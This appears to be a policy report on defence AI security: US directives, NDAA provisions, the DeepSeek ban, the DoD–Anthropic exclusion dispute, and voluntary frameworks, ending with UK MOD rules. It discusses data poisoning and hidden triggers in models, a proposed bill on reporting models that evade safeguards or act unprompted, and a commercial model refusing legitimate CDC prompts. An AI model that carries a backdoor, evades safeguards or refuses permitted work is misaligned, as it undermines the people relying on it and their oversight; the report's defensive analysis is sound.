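The CNSS policy would probably have the most direct legal effect, because CNSS already sets the security rules for national security systems. The partnerships are voluntary. They are partly meant to stop "malicious distillation", a form of model extraction, and could include shared threat intelligence, staff vetting and joint red-team exercises.

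Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the agencies met the October deadlines. White House officials review the baseline practices and test methods before publication, so the agencies could have finished them on time without releasing anything. A classified annex, due by 3 September, may contain further requirements. Project teams working on classified systems can ask their security office about it.

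### The directive on autonomous weapons

DoD Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and engage targets with some degree of autonomy. DoD first issued it in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to a March note from the Congressional Research Service (2026). NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. DoD does not appear to have published the update by early December 2026, three months after it was due, so teams should keep following the 2023 version.

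That version contains some of DoD's clearest requirements for security against deception. Designers must include anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or unauthorised interference could cause. The directive lists cyberattacks, spoofing and decoys as possible causes of failure, and it requires weapons to work against adversaries who adapt. A team that put the imagery model into a weapon would therefore have to consider deceptions such as the painted truck.

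A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the Secretary of Defense in a letter that a rapid update could endanger US and allied forces. He asked how DoD would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted that DoD has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review process. This makes it hard to know how much protection the current rules provide, or how much of it a faster process would remove.

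Others want the update to cover more systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that DoD should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon itself. Under that definition, the imagery model would probably stay outside the directive as long as analysts only used it to sort frames. It would come much closer to being covered if another program used its flags to choose targets. This approach makes sense for security because an attacker who can corrupt the target list can redirect a strike without breaking into the missile.

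### Proposals in Congress

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would make large AI suppliers report more to DoD. The bill would apply to companies with DoD agreements for AI worth at least $100 million, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 8 October 2026). It is aimed at the largest developers, four of which signed agreements worth up to $200 million each in 2025. The company that built the imagery model would probably be too small to be covered.

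DoD would have 180 days to write the reporting rules. Companies would have to disclose their security practices, who can access the weights, and any concerning behaviour by their models, such as evading safeguards or acting without a prompt. They would have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and dangerous flaws or behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue was material. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that the information was still accurate.

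DoD's existing contract clause also has a 72-hour deadline, but it mainly concerns incidents that affect covered defence information. A company could lose the weights of a general commercial model without triggering the clause. The bill would close that gap for the largest suppliers and give authorising officials information about a model's behaviour that a scan cannot provide. Companies would still make the 90-day certifications themselves, with the weakness that the LOGZONE case exposed.

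The bill was only a proposal in October. A similar but weaker June amendment to the 2027 defence act, filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would have had DoD issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on insider threats. Senators Adam Schiff and Banks also filed an amendment on AI security threats, but the Congressional Record shows that it was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning it was available for debate but the Senate had not taken it up.

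The 2027 defence act was close to completion but not yet law when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would set up a pilot programme for AI systems to test automated tools for managing data security. Such tools typically find where sensitive data is stored and who can access it. The pilot would create no general duty for other projects, though its results could influence the monitoring that DoD requires under section 1513.

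A May draft from a House subcommittee went further. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* summarises three provisions:

- a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across DoD (section 1501)
- a framework for approving and deploying new AI models quickly (section 1512)
- an update of Directive 3000.09 and related policies, extended to AI that supports or materially influences decisions about force (section 1513)

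The incident programme would be the most useful of these for security, because a unit that discovers a new way to fool a model now has no dedicated DoD-wide channel for warning other units that use the model. The third provision could bring the imagery system under weapons policy even if analysts checked every flag.

A provision in the May draft may not have survived the negotiations, so readers can check for all three by title in the cyberspace part of the final act. Section numbers are unreliable. The draft's sections 1512 and 1513 are unrelated to the sections enacted under those numbers the year before. In the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2026 act, the provision with the same title as enacted section 1512 was section 1531.

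### Does AI need its own layer of rules?

Supporters of separate rules argue that the general ones miss important risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* claims that section 1513 "closes a dangerous gap", especially in hardware security and the supply chain, and gives suppliers a commercial reason to design for security from the start. The group lobbied for the section, and the gap stays open until DoD writes the framework. Its argument about incentives is still reasonable, because a supplier that expects to lose contracts if it protects its weights poorly has a reason to spend money on protecting them before a theft.

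The hardware example is less persuasive because DoD already has supply chain rules for the components of military systems. Poisoned training data and a commercial developer's model weights are better examples. The 110 requirements for contractors do not include testing for poisoned data, and the weights can fall outside the contractor rules altogether.

Critics can argue that much of the new material duplicates existing rules. The imagery team could eventually have to follow a policy under section 1512, contract terms under section 1513, a CNSS policy and the baseline practices under NSPM-11, on top of the RMF and the tailoring guide. All are likely to require access limits, monitoring and supply chain records. If each required its own form of evidence, a small developer would spend money proving the same thing several times. The documents' requirements could also diverge, as those in the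 two revisions of SP 800-171 already have.

Congress evidently took this objection seriously, because section 1513 requires DoD to reuse existing standards where it can. To the extent feasible, DoD must also design the extra requirements for its most capable systems so that they suit all its software. Shared requirements work for encryption, account management and logs, but not for tests against poisoned data or disguised vehicles, because most software has nothing equivalent to test.

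DoD could avoid most of the duplication by letting one package of evidence satisfy all the new rules. The September instruction already requires authorising officials to accept standard, machine-readable evidence from DoD's shared software platforms instead of repeating assessments. Extending this requirement to AI would mean agreeing on a common format for the results of attacks on a model. The test methods ordered under NSPM-11 would be a good place to define that format.

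## Powers to exclude AI suppliers and models

Some rules bar a company or a model outright, so a supplier can meet every security requirement and still lose its military business. In the 2026 defence act, Congress banned AI from certain foreign developers and countries. DoD also has general powers to exclude suppliers it considers a risk, and in March 2026 it used two of these powers against Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models.

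### The ban on DeepSeek and other foreign AI

Section 1532 of the act requires DoD to keep "covered" AI out of its systems and remove any already there. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* lists AI from these developers:

- DeepSeek, its Chinese parent company High Flyer, and any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports
- companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or under unmitigated ownership, control or influence from those countries
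- companies on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List
- companies on the US list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States

An indirect High Flyer stake of 20% can bring a developer under the ban. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, a summary in the AGORA archive, uses "covered artificial intelligence" only for products of DeepSeek, High Flyer and its associates, and "covered artificial intelligence companies" for the other developers. Freshfields treats both groups as banned, and a buyer should do the same unless its lawyers find that a particular duty applies only to the first group.

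Congress gave DoD until 17 January 2026, 30 days after enactment, to remove the excluded AI. Contractors must not use it in their work on DoD contracts. A company that uses the same coding tools for all its customers may find it simplest to ban the excluded AI from all its work.

The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers case by case. *AI Law Wiki's NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists the grounds as scientific research, training, evaluation, and national security functions such as counterterrorism and counterintelligence. A DoD laboratory could therefore ask to study a DeepSeek model that an adversary's forces use, but a lower price alone would not give a contractor grounds for a waiver. Section 6604 separately requires intelligence agencies to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek from national security systems.

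### DoD's general powers to exclude suppliers

The ban depends on who developed the AI, so DoD does not have to show that a particular model is dangerous. DoD's general exclusion powers, however, require a finding of risk.

Section 3252 of Title 10 lets DoD exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems. The Secretary must find a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. He must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also explain the decision to congressional committees. DoD's regulations also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

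Section 3252 does not require DoD to give the supplier advance notice, though constitutional guarantees of due process still apply. DoD may also withhold its reasons if it finds that disclosing them would pose a greater risk to national security than withholding them (Goodwin, 2026). In Anthropic's case, DoD disclosed the documents behind its decision only after the company sued. A federal district court then reviewed the decision under ordinary administrative law.

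The second power comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Section 4713 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, lets any agency head exclude a supplier after a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, but an agency can act sooner to address an urgent national security interest. The supplier has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

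The 2018 act also created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that can recommend exclusion and removal orders. An exclusion order bars agencies from buying a product or buying from a supplier, and a removal order requires them to remove a product from their systems. If an exclusion order covers the whole government, agencies must help remove the items from existing contracts. Officials cannot issue an order just because a supplier is foreign-owned, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 41, §1323*, so this power requires more evidence than section 1532 does. An early legal analysis on Mondaq found no exclusion or removal order against Anthropic.

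### The dispute between DoD and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that DoD gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Claude also had approval for impact levels 4 and 5. Anthropic's terms for DoD allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

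In autumn 2025, during talks about GenAI.mil, DoD asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. DoD did not want any supplier to be able to veto lawful military operations. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

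Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. DoD's formal letters, dated 3 March, invoked sections 3252 and 4713. Quartz (2026) reported that DoD had never before applied the designation to an American company.

DoD's chief information officer then gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the restriction into current and future contracts. Hegseth's announcement would also have barred contractors from using Claude outside their Pentagon work, such as for a shipbuilder's payroll. DoD later conceded that no statute supported that wider ban. By April, MeriTalk reported, contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. The company that builds the imagery model would have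 had to stop using Claude on that project, but its sales staff could have kept using it for commercial customers.

DoD relied mainly on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour or disable it during an operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and had told DoD that it did not object to that use. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more broadly, in support of the government, that a supplier's control over critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

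Anthropic replied that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once DoD has deployed it. A new version has to be trained as a replacement, and DoD and its cloud providers test it before use. The company also argued that DoD had misused the law to punish it for its public views on AI safety.

### The court rulings so far

Anthropic sued in two courts because the two laws have different review procedures. The table compares the California order with the appeals court's decision, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

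| Question | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date and law | 27 August 2026, section 3252 | 25 September 2026, section 4713 |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |
| What counts as a risk? | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, whatever the motive |
| Did DoD follow the procedure? | No, and the errors mattered | Any error over notice was harmless because Anthropic could respond later |
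| Did DoD punish protected speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The courts' readings of the two statutes are compatible, but the courts disagree about why DoD acted. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under section 3252, which defines risk more narrowly than the other statute does.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, thought even the broader law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that any replacement supplier would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

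The section 4713 exclusion remains in force, so contractors should not use Claude in DoD work without written permission. The California court set aside the section 3252 designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judge also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings for the executive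 in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

### Whether DoD had a technical reason

In the California case, DoD defended its exclusion of Anthropic by arguing that the company might poison a future version of Claude. It stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models. The exclusion was not based on a flaw that testers had found in Claude, and DoD conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The D.C. Circuit also accepted that future versions posed a risk, reasoning that DoD "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

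That is a legitimate concern about availability and integrity. A model's training can make it refuse a task. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths.

Every developer shapes its models through training, however, so DoD needed a reason to single out Anthropic. It cited a lack of trust, arguing that the company's refusal of DoD's terms, public criticism and questions about the operation made interference more likely. The California court found no evidence for that inference and noted that officials had kept negotiating a contract and discussing the use of Anthropic's newer Mythos model. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the Secretary's judgement about military risk.

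Anthropic was excluded despite its security clearance and cloud approvals. Tests can show whether a particular version of a model refuses military tasks, but not how far DoD should trust the supplier's future decisions. For a project team, the safest course is to agree on permitted uses before building a model into a system, and to keep a tested replacement available.

DoD could also have declined to buy Claude without designating its developer a risk. But Claude might then have remained in other contractors' products, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that a "clean break" spared DoD from examining every such use. The California court thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, and found nothing in the record explaining why DoD considered those rules inadequate.

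### Why open-weight models are harder to exclude

DoD can cut off a hosted model by closing accounts and blocking connections. An open-weight model is harder to control because anyone can download its published weights, then run and copy them without contacting the developer.

Other companies can also build such a model into their own products. Coding tools deserve particular attention in defence projects because a programmer can unknowingly use a Chinese model through an American product.

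Suppose an American start-up downloads a DeepSeek model, trains it further on vehicle reports and sells it as "RoadReader". The buyer sees an American company and an unfamiliar name, although much of the model is still DeepSeek's work. The start-up could instead train a new model on DeepSeek's answers, and the product would then contain none of DeepSeek's weights.

The ban extends to "successor AI" from DeepSeek and High Flyer affiliates, but Freshfields warns that it is unclear how broadly that term will apply. RoadReader would be a risky purchase because DeepSeek developed its underlying model. The case against the newly trained model is weaker, but a contractor should still get a written answer from the contracting officer before using it.

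A reasonable security argument for banning models by origin is that the developer could have poisoned a model with a trigger that testers never try. Running a copy on a closed network can stop it from sending data abroad, but does not remove the trigger. The ban does not help with a poisoned model from a permitted country, so buyers still have to test models from approved suppliers.

### Records that can prove a model's origin

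Freshfields expects DoD to require contractors to certify that they comply with the ban, with liability under the False Claims Act if they certify falsely. A supplier's statement that its model is "American-made" would be poor support for such a certificate. These records would be more useful:

| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Name, version and source of the original model | Where development started |
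| A hash of each weights file | Whether the delivered file matches the records |
| A log of all further training, merging and compression | Whether a banned model entered later |
| Models used to generate training data | Whether the product learned from a banned model's answers |
| Developers' ownership and funding, with dated checks against both government lists | Whether a banned company was involved |
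| AI tools used by the supplier and its subcontractors | Whether anyone used banned AI on the contract |
| Any waiver and its conditions | Whether DoD permitted an exception |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It can confirm that a buyer received the approved weights, but a hash of RoadReader alone would not reveal its DeepSeek origin. The supplier therefore needs a hash and a log entry for each stage. The buyer can also have a specialist compare the weights with those of published models, because light retraining often leaves weights close to the original's. That comparison is much less useful if the supplier trained a new model on another model's answers.

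The buyer of a hosted product usually cannot inspect the weights, so the contract should require the supplier to name the underlying model, disclose its origin and give notice before replacing it. Software projects can start with the list of models and versions that Instruction 8430.01 already requires.

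## Voluntary AI security frameworks and how they gain force

Records of a model's origin help a buyer avoid banned suppliers, but they don't show how to protect or test the model. Most of the detailed advice on this comes from voluntary frameworks, and DoD has built parts of several into its own guidance.

Some American frameworks are hard to find because their names changed in autumn 2026. According to NIST's project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (AI). NIST did not change the documents it had already published, so a search for current advice needs to include both terms.

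### General methods for managing AI risk

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: deciding who is responsible (govern), working out what the system is for and what could go wrong (map), testing for those problems (measure) and deciding what to do about them (manage). Security is one of the seven qualities it covers, which also include safety, privacy and fairness. The framework doesn't list security controls or set a pass mark.

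NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is easily confused with DoD's RMF, which leads to a formal decision by an authorising official. A team can complete the AI RMF without anyone gaining the power to stop the system. NIST intends the AI RMF for voluntary use and was revising version 1.0 in 2026, so a contract that cites it should name the version.

DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) offers a more practical tool for defence projects, the Responsible AI Toolkit. The toolkit has been renamed, and CDAO's page for the new version, *AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit*, describes it as a self-evaluation resource for managers, developers, lawyers and users. It runs at impact levels 2 and 5, neither of which may hold classified information, so the imagery team could not enter secret details about its system.

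Users of the toolkit work through an assessment called SHIELD. According to DoD's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, the assessment produces "statements of concern", short factual descriptions of risks that the team then plans to reduce. The imagery team might write that a labelling firm could mark military trucks as civilian.

The assessment uses a scoring method from DoD's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)*. The team scores each risk by its probability and consequence, chooses a remedy and scores the risk again. In DoD's example, the score of a risk with extreme consequences falls from 12 to 4 when its probability drops from "likely" to "very unlikely". The team adds up the scores in six categories: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability.

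If one AI system depends on another, some of the second system's risk carries over:

*new total = system's own total + (strength of dependency × other system's total)*

Suppose the imagery model has a technological total of 8 and relies on a second model, with a total of 10, to sharpen the pictures. If the team puts the dependency at 50%, the imagery model's new total is 8 + (0.5 × 10) = 13.

The score is simple to calculate but depends heavily on judgement. The decision-maker sets the acceptable total, and a team that lists ten small risks can score worse than one that notices only two. DoD states that the guide's questions are neither go/no-go criteria nor an authorisation to operate. An authorising official can use the scores to see what the team considered, but should rely on other evidence that the system is secure.

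ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. An annex lists 38 controls, including some on the quality and provenance of data. Unlike the other frameworks here, it lets an organisation get certified by an independent auditor.

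The certificate applies to the organisation's management system, so a certified developer could follow all its own procedures and still deliver a model that misses disguised trucks. DoD does not appear to require the standard for AI contracts, though a supplier can offer a certificate as evidence of orderly management.

### NIST's unfinished security documents

NIST is writing two documents that deal more directly with AI security. The first is the draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary set of security outcomes that organisations in any industry can use. The draft applies those outcomes to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks by people who use AI. It gives each outcome a priority and some AI-specific considerations.

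That preliminary draft of December 2025 was still the latest version in mid-November 2026, when NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST had received more than 1,400 comments, and its *Discussion Essay* (2026) summarises the main complaints. Readers wanted to know which advice was for developers and which was for organisations that deploy AI. They also wanted concrete references instead of general remarks about the supply chain, and as much attention to the origin of training data as to code.

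Commenters disagreed about whether to include an AI bill of materials, an inventory that lists models and datasets as well as the usual software components. Supporters thought it would help auditors, while opponents thought the standards and tools were too immature. NIST preferred to include it and suggested a minimum set of entries, such as training-data sources, fine-tuning datasets, evaluation results and a hash of the weights. With a standard list, defence buyers could compare suppliers' records of origin much more easily.

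The second document is a series of overlays for SP 800-53, the control catalogue that DoD's own tables draw on. NIST has proposed five use cases: AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The imagery model fits the predictive AI use case, for which NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline in January. As of 20 October, the project page listed only that outline and a concept paper, with no public draft of any overlay.

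These overlays could be the most useful of NIST's texts for DoD teams because they use control numbers the teams already know. They would still be optional, and NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. An overlay for NIST's catalogue would apply automatically to national security systems only if CNSS or another authority adopted it.

NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which the overlays will draw on. In a bulletin of 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a new draft that focuses on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December. The taxonomy imposes no duties, but contract writers can use its definitions to avoid arguments about what counts as poisoning or evasion.

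### From known attacks to security controls

MITRE's ATLAS groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate aim, such as gaining access or stealing data. The April 2025 version had 14 tactics. Poisoning training data appears under two of them, because an attacker can prepare poisoned data before breaking in or use it to keep a foothold in the system afterwards.

A team with a catalogue of attacks still needs to know which safeguards to build. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), addresses this by matching AI threats to controls in SP 800-53. It divides a system into its environment, software platform, models and data, and lists controls for each part. In total, it identifies 100 controls that AI may affect.

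SAFE-AI matches controls to threats, which is a clear improvement on the control lists in DoD's tailoring guide, where teams must work out the matches themselves. For example, its entry on "model exposure" lists 15 controls that help protect a model from theft, including access limits, encryption and tainting. The entry also describes the remaining risk, for instance that published papers may reveal how the model works. SAFE-AI also provides interview questions for assessors and fits into three existing RMF steps (prepare, select and assess).

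The mapping is uneven, though. For model poisoning, Kressel and colleagues recommend limiting access, testing continually and recording normal performance so that changes stand out. But the only control they list there is SR-3, which concerns supply chain processes. An assessor who worked from the control numbers alone would check the supplier's procedures and could miss the other recommendations.

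In SAFE-AI, Kressel and colleagues also give advice on a question that the control tables do not settle: if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner should assume that the model now contains that information. If the imagery team retrained its model on secret frames, it should therefore treat the new weights as secret and not send them back to the contractor's unclassified network. MITRE states that the report is not an official government position, so a team would cite it to explain its choices, not to prove compliance.

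### Guidance from NSA and allied agencies

NSA's AI Security Center, set up in 2023, writes guidance with other US agencies and cybersecurity agencies in allied countries. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) is for organisations that run AI built by someone else, especially where attackers have strong reasons to target it. It covers securing the hosting environment, testing the system before and during use, and protecting model weights, including by storing them in a tightly restricted part of the network.

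*AI Data Security* (May 2025) covers the data supply chain, malicious changes to data, and drift, which happens when the data a system receives in service gradually diverges from its training data. NSA wrote it with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The British government's AI code of practice is also voluntary and covers some of the same topics.

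Neither NSA document creates a legal duty, but readers may mistake them for binding rules because NSA's director also has authority to issue binding directives for national security systems. A team should check which kind of document it has before telling a supplier that "NSA requires" something.

### Poisoned training data in four texts

Suppose the imagery contractor sends 10,000 pictures to a labelling firm. One employee has taken a bribe and labels 300 pictures of a particular military truck as civilian vehicles. The model learns to ignore that truck. Four of the frameworks would lead the team to do different things:

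| Text | Main advice | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Evaluate and document the system's security | Whether the team has a documented evaluation |
| DAGR | Deal with data risks first, and score them | The scores and the reasons behind them |
| *AI Data Security* | Use reliable sources, track provenance, hash and sign data | Whether the team's tools detect an altered file |
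| SAFE-AI | Validate data before use, keep testing, apply six controls | Access, transmission and monitoring controls |

NIST names data poisoning as a security concern in the AI RMF but does not prescribe a test for it. An assessor could confirm that a team had written an evaluation for data poisoning, but would have no agreed basis for rejecting a poor one.

In DAGR, DoD ranks data as the first of six layers of risk, because problems with collection, cleaning and labelling affect everything built on them. This ranking would at least make the imagery team look at the labelling firm early. But DoD's explanation is mostly about bias and reliability, so the team might plan for honest mistakes and not for a bribed employee. The team could also lower its risk score by judging poisoning "very unlikely" after a short conversation with the firm.

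The advice in *AI Data Security* is much easier to test. An assessor could change one label in a stored file and see whether the hash check detects the change. But a matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone computed the hash. The bribed employee falsified the labels before that, so every hash would match and every signature would be genuine. The guidance also recommends screening data for anomalies, which is more likely to find 300 similar trucks with the wrong label.

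SAFE-AI gives the assessor specific controls to test. The assessor could try to add a picture without logging in (AC-14), try to alter a file in transit (SC-8) or check whether staff would notice unusual activity (SI-4). These tests would not expose the fraud, because the employee had permission to do the work. Input validation (SI-10) would probably miss both the fraud and the painted truck. Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that the trusted data used for comparison may itself be incomplete or unrepresentative.

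A more direct test is to have an independent person relabel a random sample. If 300 of 10,000 labels are false, relabelling 100 pictures has about a 95% chance of catching at least one, assuming the second person recognises the truck. If the employee falsified only 30 labels, the chance falls to about 26%, and the team would need to check roughly 1,000 pictures for a similar chance to the first case. A contract can specify the sample size and an assessor can confirm that the check took place, so requiring this check would be more useful than requiring general compliance with any of the four texts.

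### How voluntary texts have gained force

ATLAS shows how a voluntary framework can gain force indirectly. MITRE offers it as a reference, but DoD drew on it for the tailoring guide, which it now uses under Instruction 8430.01 to approve AI services for proprietary software development. A supplier of coding tools may therefore have to answer questions about ATLAS techniques that aren't mentioned in the instruction. DoD has not yet clarified which of the guide's controls it requires.

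An authorising official can make an overlay binding on one project by approving a security plan that includes the overlay's controls. The imagery team could propose items from NIST's outline now, and once the official approved the plan, an assessor would check them like any other control. Outsiders can rarely tell how often officials do this, because authorisation packages are not normally public.

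SP 800-171 is the most effective precedent for contracts. DoD's 7012 clause names it, and the LOGZONE settlement shows that an inaccurate score can cost a company money. It can be enforced because assessors can score each requirement separately. A clause that demanded "compliance with the NIST AI RMF" would leave much more open to dispute. A buyer would do better to name the version and the evidence it wants, such as a report on adversarial tests or an inventory of training data.

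Presidents can also make a voluntary framework mandatory for agencies. NIST wrote its Cybersecurity Framework as voluntary guidance, mainly for critical infrastructure, but President Trump's Executive Order 13800 required agency heads to use it in May 2017. The order did not make every later profile mandatory, so the Cyber AI Profile would probably remain optional even after NIST finishes it. In sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 defence act, Congress referred DoD to existing frameworks but left it to write the binding rules.

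DoD's toolkit has instead gained practical weight as a way to carry out department policy. CDAO's *Responsible AI* page states that the department does not develop or deploy AI unless it is aligned with DoD's AI Ethical Principles, and presents the toolkit as the way to put those principles into practice. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes a version for putting a DoD memorandum on generative AI into practice. A team can choose another method, but it may have to explain why, and using the toolkit is often easier.

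A team that has used the toolkit may also be able to reuse its answers for other frameworks and standards. Johnson (2025), DoD's chief of responsible AI, listed mappings to the NIST AI RMF, the military system safety standard MIL-STD-882E and the ethical design standard IEEE 7000 among the toolkit's additional features. A mapping saves work when two documents call for similar evidence, but it does not make either one mandatory.

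### Speed, overlap and enforcement

Supporters of voluntary frameworks argue that attacks on AI change too quickly for statutes and formal instructions. ATLAS supports this argument, because MITRE can add a technique soon after researchers demonstrate it. NIST has been slower. It aimed to issue a first public draft of its overlays early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but had not done so more than a year later. DoD revised its tailoring guide in about 12 months.

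Part of the reason is that NIST consults widely. Public workshops and 1,400 comments take time, but they exposed problems in the Cyber AI Profile, such as its vague treatment of suppliers. The delay is probably worthwhile for a document that many industries will use for years, but a warning about a new way to hijack AI agents ought to reach defence teams within days.

A stronger argument for optional frameworks is that they let teams leave out advice that makes no sense for their system. A chatbot that summarises personnel rules does not need tests with disguised trucks, and a missile-warning model needs more protection than either the chatbot or the imagery model. But teams can also leave out advice because it is expensive or inconvenient, and DoD already has a formal process, called tailoring, for recording legitimate exceptions.

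The overlap between frameworks creates extra work. DoD's tailoring guide divides an AI system into the model and its infrastructure, SAFE-AI divides it into four parts, and DAGR ranks six layers of risk. A small contractor could end up describing the same access limit under three different headings. The additional NIST profiles and overlays may make this worse unless NIST provides good mappings between them.

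Some evidence suggests that the frameworks' coverage is patchy. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) audited the NIST AI RMF, a British data protection toolkit and a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI. They identified 136 security concerns across the three and scored them for severity, exposure to attack and likely causes. By their count, the NIST framework failed to address about 69% of identified risks, and the British toolkit left 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved.

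Those percentages depend on what the study counted as a concern. NIST also wrote the AI RMF as a general method and refers readers to its other publications for security controls, so a low score for the framework alone is not surprising. The study still supports the view that a supplier's claim to follow the AI RMF is weak evidence of security.

The audit compared documents, so it cannot show whether organisations that adopted them suffered fewer successful attacks. NIST's website links to examples of organisations using the AI RMF, but examples chosen to illustrate a framework do not measure its effect. A better study would give the same attack team access to similar systems before and after their owners adopted a framework, and compare how many attacks succeeded. DoD is well placed to run this study because it has red teams and many comparable projects.

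Until results like that exist, DoD has little reason to make a whole framework compulsory. It could still require individual practices that assessors can test, such as signed training data and independent checks of labels. MITRE and NIST could then keep revising their frameworks without forcing contractors to renegotiate each time.

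## The United Kingdom's rules for defence AI

In the United Kingdom, the person in charge of a defence programme is accountable for its security risk. An AI project must follow three sets of Ministry of Defence (MOD) rules: Secure by Design for the security of the system, JSP 936 for the AI in it, and the Cyber Security Model for its suppliers. These rules bind MOD staff as department policy and companies through their contracts, but none is a statute.

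| Document | Version and date | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure by Design requirements | Industry Security Notice 2023/09, 21 July 2023 | MOD teams, and suppliers through contracts |
| JSP 936, Part 1 | Version 1.1, November 2024 | MOD staff |
| Cyber Security Model | Version 4, in force since 3 December 2025 | MOD buyers and their suppliers |
| Defence Standard 05-138 | Issue 4, 14 May 2024, with new scope text of 30 March 2026 | Suppliers whose contracts require it |
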